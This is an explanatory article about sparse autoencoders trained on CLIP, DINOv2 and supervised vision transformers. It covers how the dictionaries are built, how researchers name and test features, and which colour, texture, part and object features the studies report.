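# What sparse dictionaries find inside CLIP and other vision transformers

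## What is a sparse dictionary of an image encoder?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, which other programs use to sort, search or describe pictures. The lists hold a lot of information, but people can't read it directly because no single entry stands for "dog" or "blue". A sparse dictionary is a second, simpler network that researchers train on those lists. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions, picked from a learned set of many thousands. Researchers then look at the pictures in which a direction is strongest and try to name what those pictures share. The most common kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

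### One image through a vision transformer

Most encoders that researchers have studied this way are vision transformers (ViTs). In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) gave a transformer, the network design behind language models, pieces of a picture in place of words. Their ViT-B/16 (the "Base" size, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels) is a good example.

The network cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 squares, which makes 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned matrix maps them to a new list of 768 numbers, called a patch token. (The two counts match by coincidence; the "Large" model maps to 1,024.) The network then puts a class token, often shortened to CLS, at the front of the sequence. This vector belongs to no patch, starts out identical for every photograph, and gathers information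 about the whole image as it passes through the layers. Last, the network adds a learned position vector to each token, because nothing else in the sequence records where a patch came from.

So 197 vectors of 768 numbers enter a stack of 12 layers. Each layer does two things:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

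MSA is attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mix of information from all the others. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately, and LN rescales the vectors beforehand. For dictionaries the important part is the plus sign. Neither step overwrites a token; each adds something to it. A token at the top of the stack is therefore its starting vector plus 24 additions, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After several rounds of mixing, a patch token may hold a good deal that came from elsewhere in the picture. (A few, the unusually long "high-norm" tokens, mostly carry information about the image as a whole, and some newer models include spare "register" tokens to take over that job.)

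After the last layer, the network rescales the class token and uses it as the representation of the image. CLIP then applies one more linear map and outputs the result as its embedding.

A researcher can train a dictionary at almost any point along this path, and has to choose the layer and the tokens. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on the residual stream after every layer of a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, and others on the MLP output alone. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers three encoders, with one dictionary per layer trained on all the tokens together. Other dictionaries use only the class token or only the final embedding.

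Patch tokens also provide far more training data than class tokens. Most of these dictionaries train on ImageNet, a labelled photo collection with about 1.3 million training images. In a ViT-B/16, each layer therefore yields about 1.3 million class tokens and around 250 million patch tokens, though many of the patch tokens are near-duplicates from neighbouring squares of the same sky or lawn.

### Three ways to train the encoder

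Three encoders with nearly the same architecture keep turning up in this literature, and they differ in what their training rewarded.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the supervised ViT on labeled image sets such as ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 classes) and an in-house Google set (303 million images in 18,000 classes). The layer that predicts the label takes only the class token as input, so training shapes the patch tokens only through the information the class token takes from them.

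In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs they collected from the internet. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible matches between an image and a text, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs (the dot product of the two embeddings after scaling both to length one) and lowers it for the other N² − N. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion possible matches. They argued that ordinary language covers a far wider range of visual concepts than any fixed list of classes. If they are right, a dictionary of CLIP should include concepts that no ImageNet label mentions. In the ViT versions, the training signal again enters through the class token.

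*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) used no labels or captions. It trained a "student" network to match a "teacher", a slow-moving average of earlier versions of the student. One part of the loss trained the student's class-token output to match the teacher's when the two networks got different crops of the same picture. The other part trained the student to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. DINOv2's patch tokens therefore have their own training target, unlike those of the other two models.

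Oquab and colleagues wanted to avoid captions because a caption only approximates what is in a picture and may leave out pixel-level detail. They selected 142 million training images, largely by searching 1.2 billion web images for ones that resembled curated collections, including ImageNet and a landmarks dataset. Labelled datasets therefore strongly influenced which images the model was trained on, even though the loss used no human labels.

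### Why single neurons are hard to read

Collecting the images that most strongly activate a single neuron, meaning one of the 768 positions in the token vector or one unit inside an MLP, usually reveals little about such a network, because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Joseph and colleagues compared the top images for CLIP's own neurons with those for dictionary features. The images for each feature shared an attribute, such as blond hair or a water background, while the neurons' images were a jumble. That comparison used features picked for a task, so it probably shows a larger contrast than a random sample would. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives better evidence from a blind test, which drew 640 visualisations per layer at random from neurons and features. Raters marked each one as interpretable,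 maybe or not, without knowing whether it came from a neuron or a feature. The researchers and a separate group of 16 people from outside the field both rated features well above neurons in every layer.

There are two possible explanations, and both may be true. One is that training doesn't force the network to align a concept with a single position in the vector. The network could represent "fur" as a direction that involves two hundred positions.

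The other concerns the number of available directions. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, and an encoder trained on hundreds of millions of pictures presumably needs more concepts than that. But the space can hold far more directions if they only have to be nearly at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.036. Suppose a token contains 33 concepts, each at strength 1. Measuring one of them with a dot product also picks up stray signal of about √32 × 0.036 ≈ 0.2 from the other 32, which is tolerable. With 500 others, the stray signal is around 0.8 and the measurement is nearly worthless. So the packing works only if few concepts are present at once, which sparse dictionaries assume. An encoder could therefore store its concepts this way, but the evidence that CLIP does is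 indirect. Dictionaries built on this assumption yield units that people find easier to interpret.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder half takes a token vector *x* and gives every dictionary entry a score, nearly all of which end up as zero. The decoder half multiplies each surviving score by that entry's direction and adds up the results. In the TopK form:

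$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b$$

Here *b* is a learned offset, roughly the average token. *z* holds one activation per dictionary entry, the columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub> are the entries' directions, and *x̂* is the rebuilt token. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², with no separate sparsity term because *k* already sets the sparsity.

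The older L1 form, which papers often call "vanilla", gets its sparsity from a penalty:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b) + c), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

ReLU turns negative scores into zero, *c* is a learned threshold for each entry, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on activations. Each direction is fixed at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, without making the activations sparser.

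The penalty makes activations too low. If a token consists of a single feature at true strength *a*, the loss is (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. Every activation is therefore too low by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. TopK has no such bias, but it uses the same number of features for a patch of blank wall as for a crowded shop window. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested language models and found that, for a given reconstruction error, TopK disturbed the host model's output less than the alternatives did. TopK has since become the common choice for images too.

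As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a token has 4 numbers instead of 768, the dictionary has six entries, *k* is 3 and *b* is zero. The token for a patch of a brown dog at the left of the frame is *x* = (5.8, 2.8, 1.0, 1.7). The encoder half gives a score of 5 to the entry that people have named "fur", 2 to "brown", 1 to "left side of the frame", 0.4 to "wheel", and negative scores to "water" and "sky". TopK keeps the three highest-scoring entries, and the decoder half adds them up, each weighted by its score.

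| Feature | Direction | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5 | (3.0, 4.0, 0, 0) |
| brown | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 2 | (1.2, 0, 1.6, 0) |
| left side of the frame | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| rebuilt token | | | (4.2, 4.0, 2.2, 0.8) |

The error is *x* − *x̂* = (1.6, −1.2, −1.2, 0.9), with a squared length of 6.25. The token's squared length is 45.37, so the dictionary leaves about 14% of it unexplained. The error is at right angles to all three directions, so changing the strengths of those three features would not shrink it, and only adding a fourth feature could.

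The example also shows why a single neuron can be hard to interpret. The first number in the rebuilt token is 4.2, of which 3.0 comes from fur and 1.2 from brown, so sorting pictures by that number would mix furry things with brown things. A plain dot product of *x* with the "brown" direction gives 4.28, more than double the right answer, because "brown" overlaps with "fur" and with "left side of the frame". The encoder half has its own weights so that it can correct for some of this overlap.

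### Feature, L0, expansion factor, dead feature

A feature is one entry of the dictionary. It has a direction and an activation, which gives its strength in a particular token. People name features later (for example, "fur"), and these names are interpretations that may be wrong.

The expansion factor is the number of dictionary entries divided by the length of the token vector. Joseph and colleagues used 64, which turns 768 numbers into 49,152 features. Although the network is simple, its two matrices hold about 75 million weights, compared with 86 million in an entire ViT-Base.

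L0 is the average number of features active on one token. (Some papers also use "L0" for layer 0, so "L0#5" is the fifth feature of the first layer.) TopK sets L0 directly, while in the L1 form it depends on λ. Lowering L0 generally reduces reconstruction accuracy. One of Joseph and colleagues' dictionaries, trained on the MLP output of CLIP's first layer, had an L0 of 57 and explained 89% of the variance. With a penalty ten times weaker, L0 rose to 598 and the explained variance to nearly 99%. The second dictionary is much harder to interpret because each patch has about 600 active features on average. Their CLIP model turns an image into 50 tokens, so an L0 of 57 means nearly 2,900 activations per image, often with the same feature counted on many patches.

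These dictionaries don't describe the part of the signal they fail to reconstruct. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. Joseph and colleagues' TopK dictionaries with *k* = 64 explained between 68% and 83%, depending on the layer. The two studies may measure variance differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but Joseph and colleagues' dictionaries miss up to a third of the signal in some CLIP layers. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the encoder lacks the concept.

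A dead feature is a dictionary entry that never activates on the data examined, and papers differ on how much data to examine. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses about 33,000 vectors (32 training steps of 1,024 each). The 10-million-token threshold comes from work on text and is awkward for images, because the number of images it requires depends on which tokens the dictionary is trained on. A dictionary trained on all tokens of a ViT-B/16 reaches 10 million tokens in about 51,000 images, while one trained only on class tokens needs 10 million images, nearly eight passes through ImageNet.

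A feature in a TopK dictionary is dead if it never ranks among the top *k* on any token, and a large component common to all tokens can cause this for most entries. The component raises or lowers each feature's score by a fixed amount, depending on how well the feature's direction aligns with it. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives the extreme case for randomly oriented features. When the common component is much larger than the differences between tokens, the same *k* features are selected every time and a share of 1 − *k*/*n* of the *n* entries is dead, which is 99.2% for *k* = 64 and *n* = 8,192. Real dictionaries do much better, partly because researchers subtract the average first. They also commonly add an auxiliary loss that trains dead entries to reconstruct the remaining error *x* − *x̂*. Gao and colleagues found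 that this left almost no dead features by the end of training, though it is unclear how meaningful the revived entries are.

### The first dictionaries of CLIP

Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1997 that the visual cortex might use a sparse code. The present method came to image encoders from language models, where sparse autoencoders drew wide attention in 2023, and it was applied to CLIP in 2024. Joseph and colleagues credit Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas as among the first to extract readable features from CLIP's image encoder. Fry trained a dictionary on the class token. Daujotas trained his on CLIP's embeddings, then changed individual features to edit the pictures that an image generator made from them. Also in 2024, in *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues trained dictionaries for three CLIP encoders, a convolutional ResNet-50 and two ViTs, and used CLIP's text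 encoder to name the features automatically. Their examples range from the colour maroon to "conversation". Fry's and Daujotas's dictionaries also held features for periods, places and relations. All three projects worked with vectors that summarise a whole image. Patch tokens and early layers remained largely unexplored until later studies examined each layer in turn.

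## How do researchers decide what a feature means?

A trained dictionary contains no names, so researchers have to find them from other evidence, most of it pictures.

### Top images and top patches

Researchers usually decide what a feature means by looking at the ImageNet pictures in which it is strongest. Fry put the top 16 for each feature in a grid. When nearly all of them show mushrooms, the feature is easy to name. But the grid can only include pictures that are in the collection. Fry interpreted one feature as Harry Potter, though many of its top images showed bridges, which he attributed to the contents of ImageNet.

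A class-token dictionary gives each picture one activation per feature, so ranking the pictures is simple. A patch-token dictionary for a ViT-B/16 gives 196, which researchers have to combine before they can rank the pictures. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained a dictionary called PatchSAE on all the tokens from the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers and merged the patch activations into one score per picture. As a result, the top images tend to be those in which the feature covers much of the frame. They also checked the same features on smaller, specialised datasets. The features generally picked out the same concept when a dataset contained it, and otherwise activated weakly or on unrelated pictures. So the names given to features probably don't depend entirely on ImageNet's photographs.

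Whole images are little help in the early layers, where a feature may fire on a single patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives the example of a first-layer feature for L-shaped corners, which fires only when the corner falls inside one patch and not when it is split between two. The full photographs would look unrelated to a viewer. The researchers therefore showed the top patches next to the top images, much as people who study language models highlight the word on which a feature fires. Early features that had looked meaningless then became consistently readable. For late layers, they added a "logit lens", which applies the model's final classification step to the feature's direction and lists the classes with the highest scores.

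Top images and top patches show only the extreme end of a feature's activity, so they are weak evidence of what the feature responds to at lower activations. A feature might be strongest on sixteen tennis courts and also fire, more weakly, on thousands of pictures with no tennis in them. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) used a measure called Clarity that covers nearly the whole range. It takes all the images that activate a feature above a tiny threshold, computes the CLIP similarity of each pair, and averages the result over features. On ImageNet, a published dictionary of CLIP's class token scored 0.519, only slightly above the 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The dictionary had an L0 of 916, so the average included a great many faint activations, and a sparser dictionary would probably score higher. CLIP similarity may also miss a shared colour or texture.

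### The blind rating study

The best evidence that people can read these displays is the blind test in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. Features scored well above neurons in every layer, both with the researchers and with 16 outsiders. Raters answered "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) and added a short explanation. The researchers rated first, but because they knew the field and might see patterns out of habit, they also recruited the outsiders, who were undergraduate and graduate students with no background in interpretability.

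Features in the early and late layers scored well, while those in the middle layers scored lower. According to the researchers, middle-layer features often represent something abstract that takes effort to spot, such as the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a perspective view. That may be right, but the ratings can't confirm it, because a meaningful feature that is hard to put into words gets the same "no" as a feature with no meaning.

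A "yes" in the study means only that a rater found a pattern in the top patches and images. Two raters can both answer "yes" with different patterns in mind, and both can be wrong about what the feature tracks. The researchers then sorted 200 features per layer into categories such as colour, texture and object, and cross-checked one another's interpretations. Cross-checking reduces careless mistakes, but it doesn't help when the pictures mislead everyone in the same way.

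### Class labels as a summary

Nobody can look at 49,152 grids of pictures, so researchers also compute statistics from the labels that ImageNet already provides. The most common is label entropy, which Fry used and Lim and colleagues define as follows. For one feature, take its top images, add up the activations for each class *c* to get *s*<sub>c</sub>, and turn the sums into shares:

$$p_c = \frac{s_c}{\sum_{c'} s_{c'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

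If all the top images show hens, hens' share of the activation is 1 and the entropy *H* is 0. If the activation splits evenly between hens and ostriches, *H* is log 2, or 0.69. If ten images from ten different classes activate the feature equally, *H* is log 10, or 2.30. This is the maximum for ten images, so a feature that fires on twenty classes can get the same score as one that fires on eight hundred.

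Entropy is hard to interpret alone, because a high value can mean either noise or a real concept that cuts across classes. Lim and colleagues plotted how often each feature fires against how strongly it fires when it does, and found two large clusters. In the cluster of rare, weak features, many of those with high entropy had no recognisable meaning. In the cluster of frequent, strong features, low-entropy features usually represented a specific class, while one high-entropy feature represented a style that its top images shared. Fry found a similar split, with the vast majority of his features in the weak cluster.

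The measure also depends on how ImageNet divides its classes. Of the 1,000 classes, 118 are kinds of dog, and Fry's dog features had much higher entropy than his others because their top images mixed breeds. A feature for dogs in general could therefore look less specific than a feature for one household object. Lim and colleagues partly address this by using the standard deviation of the class labels. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy by meaning, and related classes tend to have nearby numbers. High entropy with a small standard deviation therefore suggests a broad category such as dogs, while high entropy with a large one suggests something like a colour or a style.

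Lim and colleagues showed that class statistics pick out features that matter to the model. They replaced CLIP's layer-11 output with the dictionary's reconstruction, which lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%, and then switched features off. Removing the features most often active in a class's images lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random features made little difference unless the number was large. But a feature can help to identify a class without representing that class. Among the most active features on two pictures of hens, one seemed to mean "hen", another "yellow" and another "net".

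### Names from CLIP's text encoder

CLIP offers a shortcut because it places images and words in the same space. Researchers can compare a feature's direction with the vectors for a long list of words and name the feature after the closest one. Rao and colleagues could do this in *Discover-then-Name* because they trained their dictionaries on CLIP's final embedding, where features and text can be meaningfully compared.

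Fry tried something similar with a dictionary trained on the class token at a late layer. He compared its features with CLIP's text vectors for the ImageNet labels and got no useful names. He repeated the test with the decoder's directions, and then with the dictionary's learned offset added, but neither helped. He spent less than a day on this, so the negative result is weak. The test may have failed because the remaining layers still transform the class token before it reaches the shared space. The ImageNet labels may also have been a poor vocabulary for a dictionary with features for the 1950s and for France.

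Qin and colleagues avoided the problem by changing CLIP itself. They trained a version whose embedding has 55,296 non-negative entries, with fewer than 1% active at once, so the embedding already works like a set of features. They then ran 98,619 English words through the text encoder and noted which words activated each feature most. For most features, the top words matched the top images. But one feature responded to pictures of British money, buildings and food, while its strongest words were mostly names of cities. An automated method that used the top word as the label would have named this feature wrongly, and nobody would notice without looking at the pictures.

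It isn't clear how much of this carries over to ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work on dictionaries of CLIP's shared space, in which most features responded only to images or only to text. The top words for an image-only feature are not informative. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also notes that all methods of this kind must take the name from a fixed list and can only name concepts that CLIP can represent. A procedure that takes the nearest word always returns one, even for a feature that detects a corner within a patch.

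### Synthetic images and other checks

Researchers can also generate an image for a feature by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the feature's activation. The result doesn't depend on which images are in ImageNet. Fry did this for a handful of features to check the interpretations he had drawn from their top images. The image for the tennis feature contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP", the initials of the Association of Tennis Professionals. Those letters are hard to explain if the feature only tracks green courts or white clothing.

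That is good evidence for one feature, but Fry also said that the method was too sensitive to its settings, and needed too much computation, to run on a whole dictionary. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* leaves out optimised images, citing earlier research that found them less informative than the natural images that activate a feature most and, for vision transformers, often hard to interpret.

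Drawing test pictures is a cleaner way to check a guess about simple geometry. The same researchers suspected that some features in the second layer of a supervised ViT detect curves, so they generated images of curves at many angles and degrees of bend and recorded each feature's strongest response at each angle. Each detector responded to its own particular angle, and together they covered the full circle. The guess therefore held for images that nobody had used to form it. This method doesn't work for a concept like "Harry Potter", because nobody can draw a controlled series of pictures for it.

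Fry also checked whether his features simply reproduced the model's neurons. He compared each feature's encoder direction with the output direction of every neuron in the preceding MLP and kept the best match. For random directions, the best cosine similarity fell between 0.08 and 0.14. Excluding the weak cluster, which would have dominated the count, about half of the features scored above that range, usually matching fewer than five neurons each. The other half matched no neuron better than a random direction would. The neurons would have been a poor source of names for the features, since each neuron's top images typically mixed three or four unrelated things.

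### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats a feature's meaning as a hypothesis that researchers should be able to test in a controlled experiment. Most of the methods above only show what is present when a feature is active. In a transformer, even the location of the activation can mislead, because after many rounds of attention, the token for a patch of bare floor may contain a lot of information about the person standing on it.

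Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied a CLIP ViT-L/14 with one dictionary per layer. They traced single feature activations back through the dictionary's encoder and then the layers of the network to find how much each input patch had contributed. Their best example is a feature they named "Despair". In one picture, its strongest activation was on a patch of background floor, but the tracing led back to spilled pills elsewhere in the frame. They report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to be about open mouths but fired only when eyes and a nose were also present, so they called it "roaring face".

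To test the tracing, the researchers started with a blank image and added patches of the original one at a time, measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. In all the layers they compared, the patches that tracing ranked highest restored it much faster than the patches with the highest activation. The advantage was smaller for features that fire where their subject is. The test somewhat favours tracing, because tracing looks for patches that raise the activation and the test measures exactly that. A mostly blank image is also unlike the images CLIP was trained on. Even with these limitations, the results count against the usual assumption that the patch with the highest activation is the cause.

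For each layer, Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features by hand and counted those whose top patches were in a different place from their causes. Before layer 9 there were few, and all of them fire only on the class token, which has no place in the picture. The share rose in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22, though with 100 features, sampling error alone puts that between 7% and 21%. The first 100 may also be unrepresentative, because the dictionaries were of the "Matryoshka" type, in which the earliest entries have to reconstruct the token without the later ones and tend to be the most general. As a rough guide, top patches point to the right part of the picture for most features, but not for perhaps one in seven late-layer features.

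Tracing shows a researcher which patches to look at, but not what to name the feature. "Despair" fits a frown and spilled pills, but so do "overdose" and "health warning", and the attribution map would be identical whichever name the researcher chose.

### Predicting a feature on new pictures

Even when researchers have found the right patches, several properties may appear in the same place. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features that activate on nearly the same parts of nearly the same images, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. Researchers can't distinguish the two by looking at a grid of top images. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether an explanation lets someone predict how the feature behaves on images that the explanation doesn't include.

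They used dictionaries of patch tokens from DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) and SigLIP 2 (a newer encoder trained on images and text). For each combination of encoder and dataset, they removed dead features, very frequent ones and those with more than 20% of their activation on backgrounds, then drew 1,000 of the remaining features at random. They chose five pairs of test images per feature. The two images in a pair looked very similar to the encoder, but the feature was at least six times stronger in one of them. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, was given an explanation of the feature and had to pick the image that activated it more strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

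The explanations came in several forms. One was a sentence that the same language model had written after looking at the top images, which is the usual way to label thousands of features automatically. The others gave it pictures directly: top images with the active regions marked, "bottom" images on which the feature is weak, and edited images that Gu and colleagues made by turning the feature up and down. These are the results for DINOv3, in per cent correct, on two bird datasets (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet:

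| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top, bottom and edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

On birds and cars, written descriptions did worst and were not far above chance. Part of the loss comes from summarizing pictures in a sentence. In a smaller run with 200 features, Gu and colleagues found that the model scored 72.9% when given the full set of pictures and 67.1% when given a sentence written from them. So a published list of feature names loses information even when the labelling went well. A second training run also may not reproduce the named features.

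Bottom images were the easiest addition and helped most, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points across the eight combinations of encoder and dataset. Researchers almost never publish them. Adding edited images as well raised accuracy by a further 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven combinations and lowered it by 0.7 in the eighth. With 5,000 pairs, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.65 points, so a single one-point gain is weak evidence, but gains in seven of eight combinations probably aren't luck.

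Gu and colleagues also computed two scores that other researchers use to grade descriptions automatically. The CLIP score measures how well the text matches the active region, and the other measures how much that region overlaps with the one a detector finds for the text. On birds, both scores barely changed across the different kinds of evidence (0.202 to 0.204 for the CLIP score), even though accuracy on the prediction test varied by several points. A good CLIP score is therefore weak support for a label when the feature concerns fine detail.

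The edited images are the most direct attempt to see what a feature stands for. Take a patch token *h* in which feature *k* has activation *z*<sub>k</sub> and direction *w*<sub>k</sub>. The edit is:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k$$

Multiplying a feature's activation by γ = 0 removes the feature, and γ = 4 makes it four times as strong. Gu and colleagues changed only the patches that held most of the feature's activation, ran the result through the encoder's last layer, and used a separate network to generate an image from the tokens. For one bird feature, the top and bottom images suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted the tail's pose or the bird being in flight. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the tail became whiter and little else changed. This evidence that the feature represents pale tail feathers is about as strong as any in this literature.

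Some edits don't change the feature as intended. Gu and colleagues ran the edited pictures back through the encoder and found that single patch features moved in the right direction in 64.4% of cases, not much better than a coin toss. Class-token features, which they changed indirectly through groups of patch features, did so in 87.0% of cases. The researchers attribute the failures to current limits of both the dictionaries and the drawing network. The drawing network may well also add whatever usually goes with a white tail, so some of what an edited picture shows could come from its training rather than from the feature. A researcher can at least run the same check on each feature and disregard the picture if the feature isn't stronger in it.

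## Which objects, parts, textures and scenes appear as features?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* has the broadest manual inventory of features. The researchers sorted 200 features per layer into eleven categories, for a total of about 6,600 across 11 layers each of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. The table shortens their category definitions. Most of the examples are features that the paper describes, matched here to categories using those definitions. The last two are invented.

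| Category | What the top patches or images share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Line | a straight or curved line inside a patch | horizontal lines |
| Shape | a distinct geometric shape | a round outline |
| Colour | one colour, or an abrupt change of colour | green |
| Texture | a repeating pattern | fur |
| Semantic | a high-level idea, even one with no single word for it | "communication device" |
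| Object | a concrete thing that a person can identify | a Granny Smith apple |
| Background | everything except the main object | the areas above and below an object |
| Positional | a fixed place in the frame, whatever the picture shows | one column of patches |
| Miscellaneous | a clear likeness that fits none of the above | bright reflections on metal |
| Polysemantic | several separate groups, each with its own subject | wheels in some images, faces in others |
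| Uninterpretable | nothing that the raters could find | patches with no visible likeness |

The researchers count sky, ground and a dog's nose as objects, so the "object" category mixes whole things, parts of things and large expanses. Fur can fall into two categories, because an early feature of the supervised ViT responds to it as a texture, while a late one responds to "animal fur" as something closer to a concept. The researchers acknowledge that other people might sort the same features differently.

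In all three encoders, the mix of features shifts with depth in much the same way, from lines and colours towards objects. This is a little surprising, since only CLIP learned from captions. But the encoders could still differ a lot within the eleven broad categories, because a breed of dog and a brand of car both count as "objects". The samples are also fairly small, so if 10% of a layer's features are textures, the estimate from a sample of 200 will typically fall between 6% and 14%.

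### Colour and texture

Colour features are mostly unsurprising. In the supervised ViT, several green features are active on a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, and a greyish one on a teapot. DINOv2 has white features that are active on a kitchen scale, and CLIP has a uniform blue feature that is active on a mobile phone. Colours also appear in dictionaries of CLIP's final embedding, such as Rao and colleagues' "maroon", so CLIP doesn't discard colour as it recognises objects.

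The textures include fur, ripples and the surface of a tennis ball. A texture is often many lines in a row, so whether something counts as a line or a texture can depend on the layer. On a picture of a typewriter, the researchers described DINOv2's features for the gaps between the keys as lines in the first two layers and as textures in the next two.

Other features describe the photograph rather than its subject. Fry, who worked with CLIP's class token, listed pixelation and chromatic aberration (the coloured fringes a lens can leave along sharp edges) among his textures. Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, found many more such features in CLIP's final embedding. The most active features in his dictionary were largely about image borders, compression artifacts and tiny differences in light or shadow, while dogs, objects and scenes ranked lower. It isn't obvious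 why CLIP's embedding records compression so strongly, since captions rarely mention it. One possible reason is that image quality is a clue to where on the internet a picture came from, and so to what its caption is likely to contain.

These features are also harder to verify. Daujotas tested his features by adding each one to a standard template, at 7.5 times its highest natural activation, and generating a picture. In a random sample of 200, a human judged that 88% of the pictures clearly showed the intended change. The features that barely changed the picture tended to be those for text and fine compression artifacts. The image generator may be bad at drawing compression artifacts, so a failure to produce them is weak evidence about whether those features are named correctly.

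### Object parts

Animals have the most detailed sets of part features. For a photograph of a hare, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* lists separate DINOv2 features for the eye, the area below the eye, the region between eye and nose, the snout and the whiskers. For a goose, it lists the neck, cheek, body and beak. These are the features that contributed most to the model's prediction for a single picture, so the lists may leave out parts that did not help the model recognise the animal.

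Many part features apply to more than one kind of thing. The same two "animal eye" features are active for both a hare and a goose. The supervised ViT has a feature that responds to the foreheads of many animals, as well as features for a teapot's handle and for wheels. In CLIP, one feature is active on both a mobile phone and an oscilloscope, and the researchers call it "button-equipped device" in one case and "buttons" in the other.

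That double naming shows a weakness of labels that people write while looking at a single picture. The labels differ even more for an early DINOv2 feature that is active on both animals. The researchers describe it as a texture or shape of the hare's eye, and as the left side of the goose's eye. Both descriptions may be true of those pictures, but probably neither covers everything the feature responds to. It might respond to any dark, curved edge.

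Other studies have found features for parts at least as fine. Gu and colleagues isolated one for pale tail feathers in DINOv3, and Joseph and colleagues found one for blond hair in CLIP. Both combine a part with a colour, and English has no single word for most such combinations.

### Whole objects

Features for whole objects are the easiest to recognise, and every study of late layers has found them. The supervised ViT has one that fires only on Granny Smith apples. Fry found features for mushrooms and border terriers, a broader one for African animals, and one for taxidermy that separates stuffed animals from live ones. Daujotas found features for golden retrievers and the American robin.

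Daujotas' dictionary was more than a list of object names. It had 163,840 entries, of which about 58,000 were active on at least one of his 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there were about 58 active features per class, and most of them must represent something other than the class itself.

Joseph and colleagues provide a way to measure how narrow an object feature is. They took a feature from the last layer of CLIP, set it to a very high value on every token, and recorded which words in a 5,000-word vocabulary CLIP then matched to the image. Their score sums the squared changes in the words' probabilities. If a feature moves all the probability evenly onto *n* words, the score is

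$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}$$

so a score of 1 means a single word and 0.1 means about ten. Strengthening the "dragon" feature moved everything onto "dragon". The "tree" feature moved the probability onto tree words, while "apache" spread it over words connected with helicopters, such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

Of 12,000 features, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 of those moved all the probability onto one word. So about one late-layer feature in nine behaves like a word or a small group of related words. The rest may have meanings that no word in the list covers, or may work only in combination with other features. The extreme setting could also push the network so far from normal activity that its output no longer reflects the feature. The score also doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related, so a feature that promoted "carrot"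 and "organization" equally would look as specific as one that promoted two kinds of tree.

### Scenes and backgrounds

Background features in early layers often seem to respond to plain areas. When the researchers traced how CLIP recognises a wall clock and an oscilloscope, the same second-layer feature appeared in both as the object's background. A feature that early probably responds to smooth, empty patches and leaves out the object because it isn't smooth.

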